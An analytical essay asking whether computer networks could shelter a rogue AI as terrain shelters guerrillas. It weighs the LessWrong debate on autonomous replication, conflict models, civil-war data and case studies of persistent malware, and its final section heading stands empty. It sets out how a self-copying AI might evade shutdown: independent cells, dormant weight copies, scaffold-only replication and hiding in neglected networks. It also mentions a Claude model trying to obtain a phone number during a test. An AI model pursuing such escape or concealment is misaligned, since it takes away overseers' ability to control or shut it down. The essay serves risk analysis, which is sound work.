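# Hiding and self-copying: can they give an AI what terrain gives guerrillas?

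## The comparison and the ideas it rests on

Guerrillas are fighters in a weaker force who avoid open battle and rely on surprise, concealment and time. An insurgency, an organised armed campaign against a government or an occupier, usually begins with guerrilla methods. Such forces, though short of troops and money, have outlasted far larger armies, and some have won. Some people who study the dangers of advanced AI have compared them with a rogue AI, an AI system that keeps running and acting outside the control of any person or organisation. On this view, computer networks could shelter a rogue AI as mountains and forests shelter guerrillas. Because the AI is software, it could also make working copies of itself, an advantage no guerrilla has.

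### The insurgent-cell argument

The comparison comes up in a 2024 exchange on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk. Segerie (2024) began it with *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, a post from the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris. Autonomous replication and adaptation means that an AI copies itself to new machines, finds the money to pay for them, and changes itself to escape detection and shutdown. Segerie likened such an AI to an endemic virus and called it "unkillable", arguing that a single surviving copy would be enough for it to spread again. Segerie put the chance of an irreversible, gradual loss of human control at 60% if an AI could adapt fully in this way.

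One commenter replied that the threat was overrated for AIs of roughly human ability. Such AIs, the commenter argued, would live at the fringes of society, constantly fighting off attempts to find them. To stay relevant, they would have to improve themselves as fast as the leading AI companies, with far less computing power. Once they spent large sums of money, they would also have to get past ordinary law enforcement.

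Hjalmar Wijk, who does threat modelling and risk assessment at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, conceded much of this and defended a narrower claim. Wijk assumed that the AI already has money. It would then have to get hold of GPUs (the chips that run most large AI models), install and maintain them unless it rented them from a cloud company, and keep the police from finding them and switching them off. Wijk thought governments would struggle to keep every chip out of its hands, because so many untracked ones are in circulation and some countries would probably keep laxer rules. An installation for inference (running a trained model to produce output) draws little enough power to sit in an ordinary office building. To evade the police, the AI could operate as dozens or hundreds of separate "cells", each with enough labour to work out its own security independently.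 Wijk noted that insurgent groups and hacker networks "seem to be very difficult to fully eliminate", even when their enemies spend heavily on the task. Wijk thought the AI could do all this without superhuman ability.

Wijk made the historical part of the argument in a single sentence, without naming any insurgency or saying how many survived. The argument also depends heavily on the word "independently", since one discovery can be enough to eliminate a hundred cells that share a weakness.

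Wijk claimed that roughly human-level rogue AIs, in a world much like that of 2024, might be hard to shut down completely even if the world made a concerted effort. Wijk thought these AIs would not get 5% or more of the world's GPUs, or enough to compete with a well-funded legitimate company, and that their position would probably worsen as governments and manufacturers handled new chips more carefully. The skills in question would not by themselves make a takeover, or even significant damage, possible. Those would probably require much stronger abilities, many more resources, or an AI that people had already deployed somewhere critical, such as the military. Wijk also did not think that safety work should focus mainly on "somewhat dumb" agents causing a massive disaster by copying themselves.

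Wijk had also written that a test showing an AI incapable of the necessary cybersecurity work would be fairly strong evidence that it posed no threat. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, objected that an AI could cause serious trouble without escaping, by using whatever access its developer gives it. Wijk agreed and restricted the claim to rogue agents operating independently.

### Resource convergence

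The comparison touches on an older idea in AI safety called resource convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would mostly find it useful to acquire resources. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture from March 2008, illustrated it with a robot that cares only about playing chess. More space, time, energy and matter would let the robot play more and better chess, so unless its designers take great care, it will try to get them, at other people's expense if necessary. The abstract in *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007), which presents the argument behind the lecture, pairs this drive to acquire resources with a drive to use them efficiently. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its standard form, the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis is that some intermediate aims would raise an agent's chance of reaching its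 final goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom counted resources among these aims, alongside self-preservation, stable goals, better thinking and better technology. Even an agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources forever to recheck its count, provided that acquiring them had no relevant downside.

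Guerrilla victories look like a counterexample to the idea that resources help with nearly everything, because the side with many times more resources has quite often failed to win. The French Ministry of Defence's *Fiche de lecture « How the Weak Win Wars »* (2013), a reading note on a book by the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft, reproduces the book's count of wars between very unequal sides. The weaker side won 11.8% of 34 such wars in 1800–1849, 20.5% of 78 in 1850–1899, 34.9% of 43 in 1900–1949, and 51.2% of 43 in 1950–1999. The last figure represents 22 wars out of 43, or about half, and over the two centuries the weaker side won a little under three in ten. Some of those weaker sides also fought conventionally. Still, their share of victories rose steeply, contrary to what one would expect if material strength settled the outcome. *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, a 1975 article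 by Andrew Mack, drew a similar lesson from Algeria and Vietnam, where overwhelming military superiority did not protect great powers from defeat.

Finding resources useful also doesn't mean an agent will try to seize them. Bostrom noted that expansion may not be worthwhile for agents that can't acquire resources easily, and that the case is more complicated when competitors have similar power. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that whether going rogue is rational for an AI depends on how much it values the power it might gain, how likely it is to succeed, how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, how bad failure would be, and how good its best alternative is. He gives the example of an employee who could hack her company's payment system, with an even chance of getting away with about $10 million. She would have to lie, steal and live on the run. More money would be useful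 to her, but she may still sensibly decide against it. An AI in hiding faces a similar choice whenever it considers taking another server, because each one is something else for a searcher to find.

### Substitutes and complements

Whether guerrilla success is evidence against resource convergence depends partly on what the guerrillas had in place of troops and money. Economists distinguish between substitutes and complements. On a two-mile trip to work, a bicycle and a car are substitutes because either can replace the other. Petrol and a car are complements because neither is any use for the trip without the other.

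The length of the trip matters as well, since over forty miles the bicycle is no longer much of a substitute.

A mountain range can substitute for a guerrilla force's other resources or complement them. If it lets a hundred fighters last as long as a thousand could in open country, it substitutes for nine hundred fighters. If it protects only a force that already has food, weapons and recruits, it complements those resources, and a force without them will not last in the mountains. Similarly, a good hiding place might replace some of the strength a rogue AI would otherwise need to defend itself, but the AI cannot run there without processors.

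### Surviving, growing and prevailing

Resources can buy at least three different results, and a substitute for one need not work for the others.

Surviving means continuing to exist and being able to act, which requires living fighters in the case of guerrillas but is a looser condition for software. Bostrom pointed out that agents that can copy themselves exactly may have little reason to preserve any particular body or machine, as long as something with the same goals carries on. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later text by Omohundro, adds that losing one copy among many is less of a catastrophe, although each copy would usually still protect itself because it is surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. Segerie even allowed for an AI that lies dormant on local computers and starts again later.

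Growing means gaining more copies, compute and money over time. An AI passes Segerie's threshold for growth if it can steadily earn more by running on a GPU than the GPU costs, say $1 an hour. The surplus then pays for a second GPU, then for more, and the number of copies rises exponentially until something stops it. Segerie expected a plateau, and another commenter in the same thread gave a reason for one: companies will legally run the same sort of agent and sell the same services, and their competition will push earnings down towards the cost of the compute. In such a market, an AI could cover its costs for years without growing.

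Prevailing means getting what the goal requires against people who are trying to prevent it. In guerrilla war, surviving can come very close to prevailing. Campo uses Henry Kissinger's line "The guerrilla wins if he does not lose" as the motto of *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, a podcast episode named after Mack's article. Mack's explanation was that a foreign power's own survival is not at stake, so the war is limited for that power, which can tire of fighting and leave. A rogue AI that merely survived would prevail only if survival were all it wanted, or if its pursuers had somewhere to withdraw to.

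*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a scenario exercise in Washington whose players included well-known AI thinkers and former government officials. When an AI went rogue, they responded by unplugging servers internationally. Locking everything down took a few months, and by then a copy of the AI was hiding on a few computers. The players largely agreed that they had lost. They equated the AI's survival with its victory because it was a superintelligence, which they expected to outmanoeuvre everyone else from almost any starting point. That assumption is absent from the argument of Wijk, who considers a roughly human-level AI and makes a claim only about its survival.

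### What a running AI consists of

An AI said to be "living on the internet" depends on a file and the hardware that runs it. The file holds the numbers, called weights, that training produces and that make up the model. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. On a disk, the file does nothing, needs no power and looks like any other large file. To run, the model has to be loaded into fast memory next to processors, which do roughly two arithmetic operations with each weight in use for every word or piece of a word the model produces. The processors need electricity and cooling. The model also needs a network link to do anything beyond the machine, and if it is too big for one machine, its parts need fast links to one another.

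A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. An H100, a data-centre GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2022, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need thirteen of them, which in practice means two servers of eight GPUs each. Each server can draw about ten kilowatts, as much as eight or so average American homes. Sending the weights over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes about 22 hours. Smaller models need far less hardware, and some run on a single gaming card. Larger models need more, and Wijk's rough estimate for a ten-terabyte model was twenty servers of eight GPUs each.

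A conventional computer virus is a small program, often no more than a few megabytes, that runs on the spare capacity of nearly any computer it infects. The owner may notice nothing. A large AI model can run only on machines with enough of the right memory and processors, and it takes up much of their capacity. However, a virus only repeats what its author wrote, so it stops spreading once defenders repair the flaw it relies on, while an AI could look for another way in.

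One arrangement falls between the two. Many AI agents consist of a scaffold, a fairly small program that holds instructions, memories and tools, and that queries a language model on someone else's servers. OpenClaw, a very popular open-source project, works this way. *Personality Self-Replicators* considers what would happen if such agents spread by copying only the scaffold, not the model's weights. The copy is then nearly as small as a virus, but it stops working as soon as the company that hosts the model cuts off its access.

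### The parts of guerrilla survival

"Terrain" is shorthand for several advantages that guerrillas have used together. A rogue AI might have counterparts to some of them but not others. These advantages can also conflict, because a force that gathers more supplies is usually easier to find.

| Part | What it gives guerrillas | Possible counterpart for a rogue AI |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment | Forests, mountains or crowds that keep fighters out of sight | Network traffic, power use and payments that look ordinary |
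| Dispersion | Small, separate bands, so that no single battle destroys the force | Working copies on many machines |
| Supply | Food, weapons, money and recruits | Compute, electricity and income |
| Sanctuary | A place where the stronger side cannot strike, or chooses not to | Machines in countries that will not cooperate in a shutdown |
| Enemy restraint | Limits on the force that the stronger side will use and the costs it will bear | Reluctance to switch off networks on which the economy depends |
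| Popular support | Shelter, information and silence from civilians | People who help the AI, knowingly or not |

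## What terrain does for guerrillas

Rough terrain helps guerrillas in three ways. It hides them, it slows and weakens the force sent after them, and it lets them choose when to fight. Hiding matters most, because the other advantages are of little use to a band the army can find. In *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War*, the political scientists Fearon and Laitin (2003) pointed out that active rebels often number only in the hundreds or low thousands, even in wars that kill thousands of civilians. A government that knew who they were and how to find them could destroy or capture them fairly easily, even with a weak army and police force.

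### Hiding, distance and the choice of battles

Mountains and forests are the usual examples of cover, but guerrillas can also hide in grassland. Chris Blattman, a political economist who has worked in northern Uganda, describes grassland where rebels could hide a few steps from a vehicle, a homestead or an army detachment, and often did so before an ambush. Most measures of rough terrain would class that grassland as easy ground. Armies can also try to remove cover. *Rugged Terrain, Forest Coverage, and Insurgency in Myanmar*, by Chow and Han, notes that American forces in Vietnam used herbicides to destroy forest that sheltered the Viet Cong.

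The economist Kenneth Boulding argued in *Conflict and Defense* (1962) that a side's strength falls as it moves away from home, and he called the rate of that fall the loss-of-strength gradient. In the simplest version, a side with strength H at home has strength H − sD at a distance D, where s is the gradient. Suppose a government can field 10,000 soldiers at its capital, but needs ten for every kilometre of good road to drive lorries, guard bridges and hold depots. At 400 kilometres it can still put 6,000 soldiers into a fight. If the last 100 of those kilometres run through mountains, where each kilometre ties up fifty soldiers, only 2,000 are left to fight, because the other 8,000 are keeping them supplied.

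Guerrillas also lose strength with distance, but they start close to the fighting and carry little. Linke, Witmer and colleagues, in *Mountainous Terrain and Civil Wars*, treat Boulding's idea that strength falls with distance as the main link between physical geography and the human side of rebellion. They add that the equipment that should make government forces dominant also slows them down in isolated regions. They cite Kenneth Grundy's 1971 estimate that a few square miles of mountainous jungle may protect guerrillas as well as a hundred square miles of prairie, or a thousand square miles of flat plain with roads, telephone wires and airstrips.

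In Myanmar's Hukawng Valley, the government and the rebels relied on different kinds of transport. Chow and Han quote a description by Jacob Shell, who came across a map of the armed bases there. The government's bases all lay on the Ledo Road, the valley's only road for motor traffic, so jeeps or lorries could travel between them. The rebels' bases ran in a chain at right angles to the road, through country where supplies had to move by riverboat, porter or elephant. Elephants are slower than lorries, but an army can't use lorries once it leaves the road.

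Roads and aircraft flatten the gradient, and Military Wiki quotes Boulding on "a very substantial diminution in the cost of transportation of organized violence" during the twentieth century. A helicopter can carry a patrol over a ridge in minutes, but the patrol still has to work out which part of the forest to search.

Guerrillas who can hide from a slow opponent can usually decline a battle. They can let a strong column pass and ambush a small one a week later, while the army has to guard its roads and posts every day. Armies try to force them to fight. By Chow and Han's figures, Myanmar's army has about 350,000 active soldiers and has fought groups such as the Kachin Independence Army, which has about 16,000. Chow and Han write that Myanmar's army has attacked villages to draw insurgents into larger battles, where the forest helps them less.

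### Deitchman's model

A 1962 mathematical model shows how much hiding could help a force. It builds on equations that the English engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916 to describe how two forces wear each other down. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) sets out the two standard versions of these equations. With aimed fire, a side's losses depend only on how many enemies are shooting and how well they shoot. With unaimed fire, losses also depend on how many people that side has in the area, since a shot fired blindly into a wood is more likely to hit someone when more people are in it.

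The American defence analyst Seymour Deitchman combined the two in *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare*. In his model, as *Optimization in a non-linear Lanchester-type model involving supply units* (2020) summarises it, the guerrillas can see the soldiers and aim at them, while the soldiers know only roughly where the shots are coming from and fire into the whole area.

Let G be the number of guerrillas and C the number of government soldiers. The number b is how many soldiers each guerrilla hits per hour, and a is the share of the hidden guerrillas that each soldier's blind fire hits per hour. The losses per hour are then:

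dG/dt = −aCG

dC/dt = −bG

Dividing the first equation by the second removes time and leaves dG/dC = aC/b, or b dG = aC dC. Integrating both sides shows that the quantity bG − aC²/2 stays the same throughout the fight. If it is positive, the soldiers run out first and some guerrillas remain. If it is negative, the guerrillas run out first. The sides are even when it is zero, which gives:

G = aC²/2b

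If there are 1,000 soldiers, b = 0.1 and a = 0.00002, each guerrilla hits one soldier every ten hours on average, and the 1,000 soldiers together hit 2% of the hidden guerrillas per hour. The formula gives 0.00002 × 1,000,000 ÷ 0.2, or 100 guerrillas. At the start, a force of 100 loses two guerrillas an hour and hits ten soldiers an hour. A force of 120 would win with about 20 guerrillas left, while a force of 80 would lose to the soldiers, about 450 of whom would be left.

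The value of a depends on the size of the hiding place. *Lanchester combat models*, an introduction by the mathematician Niall MacKay, explains that the strength of unaimed fire is inversely proportional to the area over which the enemy has dispersed. If the same guerrillas spread over twice the area, each blind shot is half as likely to hit one of them, so a falls to 0.00001 and 50 guerrillas are enough.

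If both sides can see and aim equally well, a different quantity, C² − G², stays constant, and the guerrillas need 1,000 fighters to match 1,000 soldiers. Hiding therefore makes up for 900 fighters, so it is a substitute for numbers in the sense used earlier.

Most real cases lie between blind fire and perfect aim, and later researchers extended Deitchman's model to include intelligence about where the guerrillas are. In a simple version, the army aims a fixed share of its shots, and those shots are as effective as the guerrillas'.

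| What the army can do | Guerrillas needed to match 1,000 soldiers |
|---|---|
| Fire blindly into an area twice as large | 50 |
| Fire blindly into the original area | 100 |
| Aim one shot in a hundred | about 175 |
| Aim one shot in ten | about 380 |
| Aim every shot | 1,000 |

If an army aims one shot in a hundred, the number of guerrillas needed rises by about three-quarters. A little knowledge of where people are hiding helps an army as much as a lot of extra firing, and armies often get that knowledge from civilians.

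The number of guerrillas needed also rises with the square of the army's size. If soldiers are firing blindly, doubling their number from 1,000 to 2,000 raises the number of guerrillas needed from 100 to 400. An army therefore does better if it stays together. Suppose 1,000 soldiers split into ten detachments of 100, too far apart to help one another. In the model, the guerrillas lose one fighter in destroying each detachment, provided they have as much room to hide each time. By choosing when to fight, a band of 100 could defeat all ten in turn and have 90 left, whereas it could only fight the whole force to a draw.

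Deitchman concluded that attacking guerrillas could beat regular troops who had more people and weapons overall. The defenders could still win by choosing suitable weapons, tactics and group sizes, but Deitchman thought it would be extremely hard to lower the high ratios of soldiers to guerrillas seen in recent successful defences.

Several of the model's simplifying assumptions favour the guerrillas. They stay hidden however often they shoot, and they stay spread evenly over a fixed area, although real fighters cluster around water, paths and good firing positions. The army keeps firing blindly and never surrounds the area, burns it or starves the guerrillas out. On both sides, each fighter shoots at a constant rate with unlimited ammunition. Nobody joins, surrenders or flees, and the fight continues until one side is gone. Real guerrillas would usually break off long before then, as would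 most soldiers.

The model also assumes that the number of fighters shrinks smoothly rather than one person at a time. That is reasonable for hundreds of fighters but not for a handful, so the result that one guerrilla is an even match for 100 soldiers should not be taken literally. The values of a and b in the example are illustrative, and with other values the advantage could be larger, smaller or absent. The model does show that a hidden force can be much smaller than its opponent without being weaker in a particular fight.

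### Evidence from civil wars

If rough terrain helps guerrillas this much, countries with more of it should have more civil wars. Fearon and Laitin tested this on 161 countries between 1945 and 1999. They counted 127 civil wars, each with at least 1,000 deaths, and estimated the chance that a war would begin in a given country in a given year. They measured terrain by the share of each country that a geographer had classed as mountainous. They also accounted for income, population, oil exports, political instability, ethnic and religious diversity, and several other factors.

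Fearon and Laitin estimated that a country that was about half mountainous, and otherwise typical, had a 13.2% chance of a civil war beginning within a decade, compared with 6.5% for a similar country with no mountains. They left thirteen wars against colonial empires out of these estimates, but mountains remained a significant predictor when they included those wars, and also when they used another research project's list of wars.

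Mountains roughly doubled the risk, but income mattered far more. The chance of a civil war starting within a decade was 18% for a country poorer than 90% of the others and 1% for one richer than 90% of them. Fearon and Laitin think that income matters mainly because richer states have better police, armies and administration. They consider a government's weakness more important than terrain to a young insurgency's prospects. For wars fought wholly or partly along ethnic lines, the estimated effect of mountains was about half as large and no longer statistically significant.

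In *Incidence, Onset and Duration of Civil Wars*, Bleaney and Dimico studied incidence, meaning whether a war is under way. Incidence depends on how long wars last as well as how often they start. Mountainous terrain was among its main predictors under each definition of civil war they used. They reason that mountains make rebellions harder to defeat. Incidence is more relevant to guerrilla survival than onset is, because a rebellion that collapses within a year still counts as an onset.

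Buhaug and Lujala (2005), however, judged the evidence linking terrain to civil war generally weak in *Accounting for Scale*, and found that the results varied with the sample and the coding rules. They blamed much of this on country-level data, since most civil wars take place in a small part of a country.

Researchers have often coded all of Russia as being at war because of fighting in the North Caucasus, a tiny part of its territory. Russia's average mountainousness is almost no guide to where those rebels hid. And if a country has mountains in the north but a rebellion in its southern swamps, it will count in a country-level study as evidence that mountains help rebels. Fearon and Laitin acknowledged that their measure left out swamps and jungle, as well as where people lived and whether there was food near the mountains. For 21 countries, they had to estimate the mountainous share from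 the difference between the highest and lowest points.

Country-level data also cannot separate the effect of hiding from the effects of other features of mountain regions. These regions are often poor and far from the capital, and their people may have had little to do with the government for centuries. Any of these could make a rebellion more likely, even if rebels never used the mountains to hide.

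To deal with some of these problems, Shaver, Carter and Shawa (2019), in *Terrain ruggedness and land cover*, published worldwide measures of ruggedness and vegetation for countries, provinces and one-kilometre squares. In *Places to hide*, Carter, Shaver and Wright (2019) combined mapped data on terrain and civil wars with data on where ethnic groups live and how much political power they have. They argued that rugged country helped separate groups form and survive, partly by keeping communities apart and partly by making them harder for states to repress. These groups were then more likely to be excluded from power, and so more likely to rebel. This exclusion accounted for up to 40% of rugged terrain's effect on civil war. That share reflects terrain's long influence on who has a reason to fight, so it should not be credited to the cover that terrain gives fighters now.

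Studies of smaller areas deal with the problem of location, but their findings conflict. *Local Determinants of African Civil Wars, 1970-2001* divides Africa into squares of 100 by 100 kilometres. Conflicts over territory were more likely in thinly populated squares near a border and far from the capital, as the loss-of-strength gradient would suggest, but they were also more likely in squares without significant rough terrain. Tollefsen and Buhaug (2015), in *Insurgency and Inaccessibility*, studied Africa after the Cold War and found that physical and social inaccessibility each raised the local risk of conflict substantially. *Ethno-Nationalist Dyads and Civil War* compares excluded ethnic groups with the governments they face, covering the world from 1951 to 2005. The risk rose with a group's distance from the capital and with the roughness of the land where it lived, though these effects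 applied to ethnic wars over territory.

These studies offer somewhat stronger evidence that distance from the capital helps guerrillas than that rough terrain does. Under Boulding's gradient, distance should matter even on flat ground, so a remote plain may shelter rebels better than a mountain an hour from the barracks.

Linke and colleagues came closer to testing whether terrain gives rebels the initiative. They mapped violence in five wars in the Caucasus and examined how each side responded to the other's attacks from one month to the next. In areas with higher ground around them, each extra government attack nearby was followed by about 9.5% more insurgent violence the next month. Government forces showed no significant response to insurgent attacks. We would expect this pattern if the insurgents could strike back from the hills and then disappear.

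However, the result depended on the size of the map squares. It appeared with squares 25 kilometres across but was not statistically significant with squares of 10 or 50 kilometres. When Linke and colleagues used administrative districts, both sides responded, the insurgents more strongly in areas surrounded by high ground and the government more strongly elsewhere. The pattern fits the theory in two of the four versions, so it is suggestive at best.

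Chow and Han's study of Myanmar offers one possible reason for the mixed findings. They counted battles between the government and insurgents from 2010 to 2018 in squares of 75 by 75 kilometres, and compared the counts with satellite data on forest. An increase in forest cover from 31% to 51% was associated with 41% more battles, but an increase from 51% to 71% was associated with 6% fewer. Fitting a straight line to a curve like this may show a weak effect or none. Mountains did not show the expected pattern, as higher ground had either fewer battles or no clear difference.

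Chow and Han also tried to separate forest as a refuge from forest as an advantage in battle. They reasoned that trees in the square where a battle takes place help during the fighting, while trees in neighbouring squares offer somewhere to rest, resupply and retreat to. Neighbouring forest had a much larger estimated effect. That estimate is shaky, because it was not statistically significant for the two larger square sizes in a second set of battle data. But it suggests that Deitchman's model, which covers only the shooting, may leave out much of what forest does for guerrillas.

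Battle counts are also an awkward measure of safety. Few battles in the deepest forest could mean either that guerrillas avoid it because they can't live there, or that they live there undisturbed because the army stays out.

The evidence supports a moderate effect of rough terrain on where civil wars happen, though results differ widely by region and method. There is less evidence on whether terrain keeps a given band alive, and hardly any on whether it helps the band achieve its goals.

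### What terrain does not supply

The terrain that hides guerrillas best is often hard to live in. Chow and Han take up an argument from Carter and colleagues that the most rugged areas, if they are rugged throughout, usually make poor long-term bases. Rebels do better where there is high ground to retreat to and gentler ground nearby where people can settle. Steep slopes and dense forest produce little food, and the farther guerrillas withdraw into them, the farther they have to carry what they eat, so the terrain hampers their supply as well as the army's.

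Guerrillas also need a supply of weapons and ammunition. In Deitchman's formula, this supply affects b, the rate at which each guerrilla hits soldiers. If a shortage of ammunition cuts b from 0.1 to 0.01, the number of guerrillas needed to match 1,000 soldiers rises from 100 to 1,000. They are as well hidden as before, but they need as many fighters as a well-armed force would need in the open. Cover can make up for small numbers only while the fighters have weapons and ammunition.

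Fearon and Laitin say that, besides a place to hide, rebels need arms and other equipment (or money or smuggled goods to pay for them), recruits, and often practical instruction in running an insurgency. Some terrain helps provide the money. Insurgents in Myanmar have sold timber from the forests that hide them, and coca, opium and diamonds have funded rebellions elsewhere. This income depends on what the land produces and whether rebels can find buyers, so a barren mountain range may provide excellent cover but no income.

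Guerrillas have to recruit from a population, and the emptiest terrain has the fewest people to recruit. Fearon and Laitin suggest that recruiting is easier where young men have poor alternatives, and that just 500 to 2,000 active guerrillas can keep a destructive war going for years under the right conditions. But even a band that wins most of its fights will shrink if it cannot replace its losses.

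Guerrillas also need information, because they can choose their battles only if they know where the army is and how strong each column is. A ridge gives them a view of only one valley, so they depend on people who live along the roads and near the barracks for the rest. Che Guevara's band in Bolivia had rough country but little local help, and it lasted less than a year.

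## Hiding in computer networks

Smoke, tracks and missing livestock can lead an army to guerrillas hiding in a forest. A running AI also leaves signatures, which are traces that searchers can use to find something hidden. How well a network can shelter an AI depends on how strong those signatures are and whether the people who could see them are looking.

### The signatures of a running model

A running model's use of memory and processing power is easy to see. Anyone who administers a GPU server can list within seconds which programs are using memory and how hard each chip is working. They usually have a reason to check, because GPUs are expensive and one that is busy when it should be idle wastes money. A model small enough to run on an ordinary office computer would probably make the machine noticeably slower and its fan louder.

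Electricity use can reveal a hidden server in a small office but is unlikely to in a large data centre. A server with eight H100s drawing ten kilowatts would account for 0.02% of the load in a 50-megawatt data centre, and nobody would spot it from the meter. In a small office, the 7,200 kilowatt-hours it uses each month could easily be the largest item on the bill. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, which people outside the building can sometimes detect. In May 2021 West Midlands Police raided an industrial unit near Birmingham that they thought was a cannabis farm, partly because a police drone had picked up a lot of heat. They found about a hundred computers mining Bitcoin on stolen electricity.

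An AI that rents its machines also leaves payment records, and opening an account often takes an email address and a phone number, which can be hard for an AI to get. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, describes a test in which a Claude model wanted a phone number so that it could open an email account. It tried several ways of getting the money for one, but all failed, and it had to find a way to do without the number.

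Network traffic is harder to avoid. A running AI needs a link to the outside world, and if it is too large for one server, it also needs links between servers, though inside a data centre that traffic may never leave the room. Agents that work together also exchange messages.

An AI's activity may be visible even if the AI itself is hidden. The same is true of botnets, which are networks of devices hijacked without their owners' knowledge. Krebs on Security (2026), the site of the journalist Brian Krebs, reported in February that the operators of a botnet called Kimwolf had started using an encrypted network called I2P to protect their control servers from a takedown. I2P's ordinary users began to report disruptions at around the same time, because Kimwolf was so large that its move onto the network disrupted their service.

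A dormant copy of the weights avoids nearly all of these signatures, since it needs only disk space. But unlike a guerrilla in hiding, it can't earn money, copy itself, or react when somebody is about to wipe the disk. A person or another running program has to load it first, and a program that does so will leave some trace, though perhaps a small one.

This weakens Segerie's argument that a single surviving copy makes an AI unkillable. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, so copies already sit on thousands of disks, and no one could collect them all. These models are unkillable now in that sense, but a copy can't do anything unless it runs, and running leaves signatures again.

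### The size objection

Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, thinks large models would be noticed when they moved between computers. In remarks to The Guardian that Futurism reported, O'Reilly said that for a skilled attacker, sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every newly hacked machine would be "like walking through a fine china store swinging around a ball and chain". O'Reilly was commenting on an experiment by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, in which models copied themselves between computers in a test network.

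Sending 100 gigabytes takes at least 13 minutes at a gigabit per second, a common speed for an office network, and over two hours at 100 megabits per second.

100 gigabytes is small for a strong open-weight model. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, takes up roughly 670 gigabytes at one byte per weight, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released that July, takes up about a terabyte. Compression can halve these figures, usually with some loss of quality. In the comments under Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), one reader wrote that GLM-5.2, a more recent open-weight model, would run on four "Sparks", small desktop machines with 128 gigabytes of memory each. That is far less hardware than a data centre, but nearly all companies would notice four new machines running at full capacity.

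The objection is strongest where somebody is watching the network. But in a 2026 post to the network operators' mailing list NANOG, Benjamin Hatton, who works for a small internet provider, described customers who call to complain that their internet is slow. The company tells them that their Android streaming box is taking up the whole connection and moving terabytes of data a day. One terabyte is ten of O'Reilly's transfers. Even after the provider has seen the signature and told them, these customers refuse to unplug the box because it gives them free television.

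O'Reilly's objection also applies more to spreading than to staying put, because the AI has to send its weights only when it copies itself to a new machine.

Another reply is that the model needed for a given level of ability keeps getting smaller. In 2022 Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, scored about 69% on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge. In 2024 Microsoft's Phi-3-mini got about the same score with 3.8 billion. At one byte per weight, PaLM takes up 540 gigabytes and Phi-3-mini under 4, so Phi-3-mini could be copied across an office network in about half a minute.

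Small models tend to know less and cope worse with long tasks than their test scores suggest, so one score is a poor guide to whether a model could look after itself on a hostile network. The ability an AI would need is also likely to rise, because if a model as capable as today's best fits on a gaming graphics card in a few years, the people searching for it will have stronger models by then. Shrinking the model answers the objection about file transfers, but it may not make the AI any better at hiding overall.

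### How long malware lasts

Malicious software has hidden in other people's computers for decades, and in at least one case researchers have measured how quickly it disappears. Conficker, a worm (a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself), was discovered in November 2008. It exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just released a fix for, but a third of machines still lacked the fix in January 2009. A group of companies and researchers then took control of most of the web addresses that infected machines checked for instructions, which largely cut the worm off from its creators. The machines kept contacting those addresses, and the group's servers logged each attempt.

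Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, used these logs to follow the infection in 62 countries from February 2009 to September 2014. The number of infected machines rose, levelled off, typically around the end of 2010, and then fell by a roughly constant percentage each week. They described the fall with this formula:

bots(t) = H e^(−γ(t − p))

Here H is the number of infected machines at the peak, p is the week of the peak, t is the current week, and γ is the rate of decline. The median value of γ was 0.009, a fall of 37% a year. At that rate, half the machines are still infected after 77 weeks, and about 10% after five years. The infection shrank by about 23% a year in the slowest countries and by more than 50% in the fastest. Six years after the campaign against Conficker began, nearly a million machines still had it, although its creators had long since abandoned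 it.

These machines were poorly hidden, since their addresses appeared in the logs every day. Several countries had set up national centres to pass such addresses to internet providers, which could then warn their customers. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that countries with these centres cleaned up faster than others.

Neglect explains much more. Software piracy and the development of information technology accounted for 78% of the variation in how widespread Conficker was in different countries at its peak, after allowing for how many people used the vulnerable versions of Windows. Other things being equal, the peak was about 5.5 times as high in countries with a lot of piracy as in those with little. People with pirated copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates for fear that one will disable their copy. In many countries, Conficker also declined more slowly than the old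 versions of Windows did, so its remaining hosts belonged to people who were slower than average to replace their computers. Two North American internet providers told Asghari and colleagues that some customers repeatedly ignored warnings, while others were reinfected soon after removing the worm.

Some providers may also have left Conficker alone because it had become harmless. People made more of an effort when it caused trouble. In April 2009, part of the botnet began selling fake antivirus software. Close to a million people bought it, and police in several countries eventually arrested members of the ring behind it. A rogue AI that did nothing noticeable might be left alone too, but it would lose that protection once it began to do damage.

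The worm's long survival also did little for its authors, because they could no longer control most of the infected machines. A million copies that cannot receive orders or change their behaviour are more like a dormant AI than an active one.

Kimwolf shows that neglect can still support an active botnet. Krebs on Security reported that by January 2026 it had infected more than two million devices, the vast majority of them unofficial Android TV boxes. Many such boxes come with malware from a separate botnet, Badbox 2.0, already installed. Another Krebs on Security article described the boxes as having no discernible security. Owners have little reason to inspect them as long as the picture is good. Investigators also found Kimwolf inside company and government networks, where one might expect more attention.

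In March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities dismantled the online infrastructure of Kimwolf and three other botnets, which together had compromised more than three million devices, according to Krebs on Security. The operators' attacks could knock nearly any target offline, which gave governments a good reason to act. However, seizing a control server does not secure the infected devices, such as television boxes, so they can remain open to other attackers. Some malware lasts far longer than Kimwolf did, such as Sality, which dates from 2003 and was disrupted by an international operation that the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) announced.

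### Two disclosures from 2026

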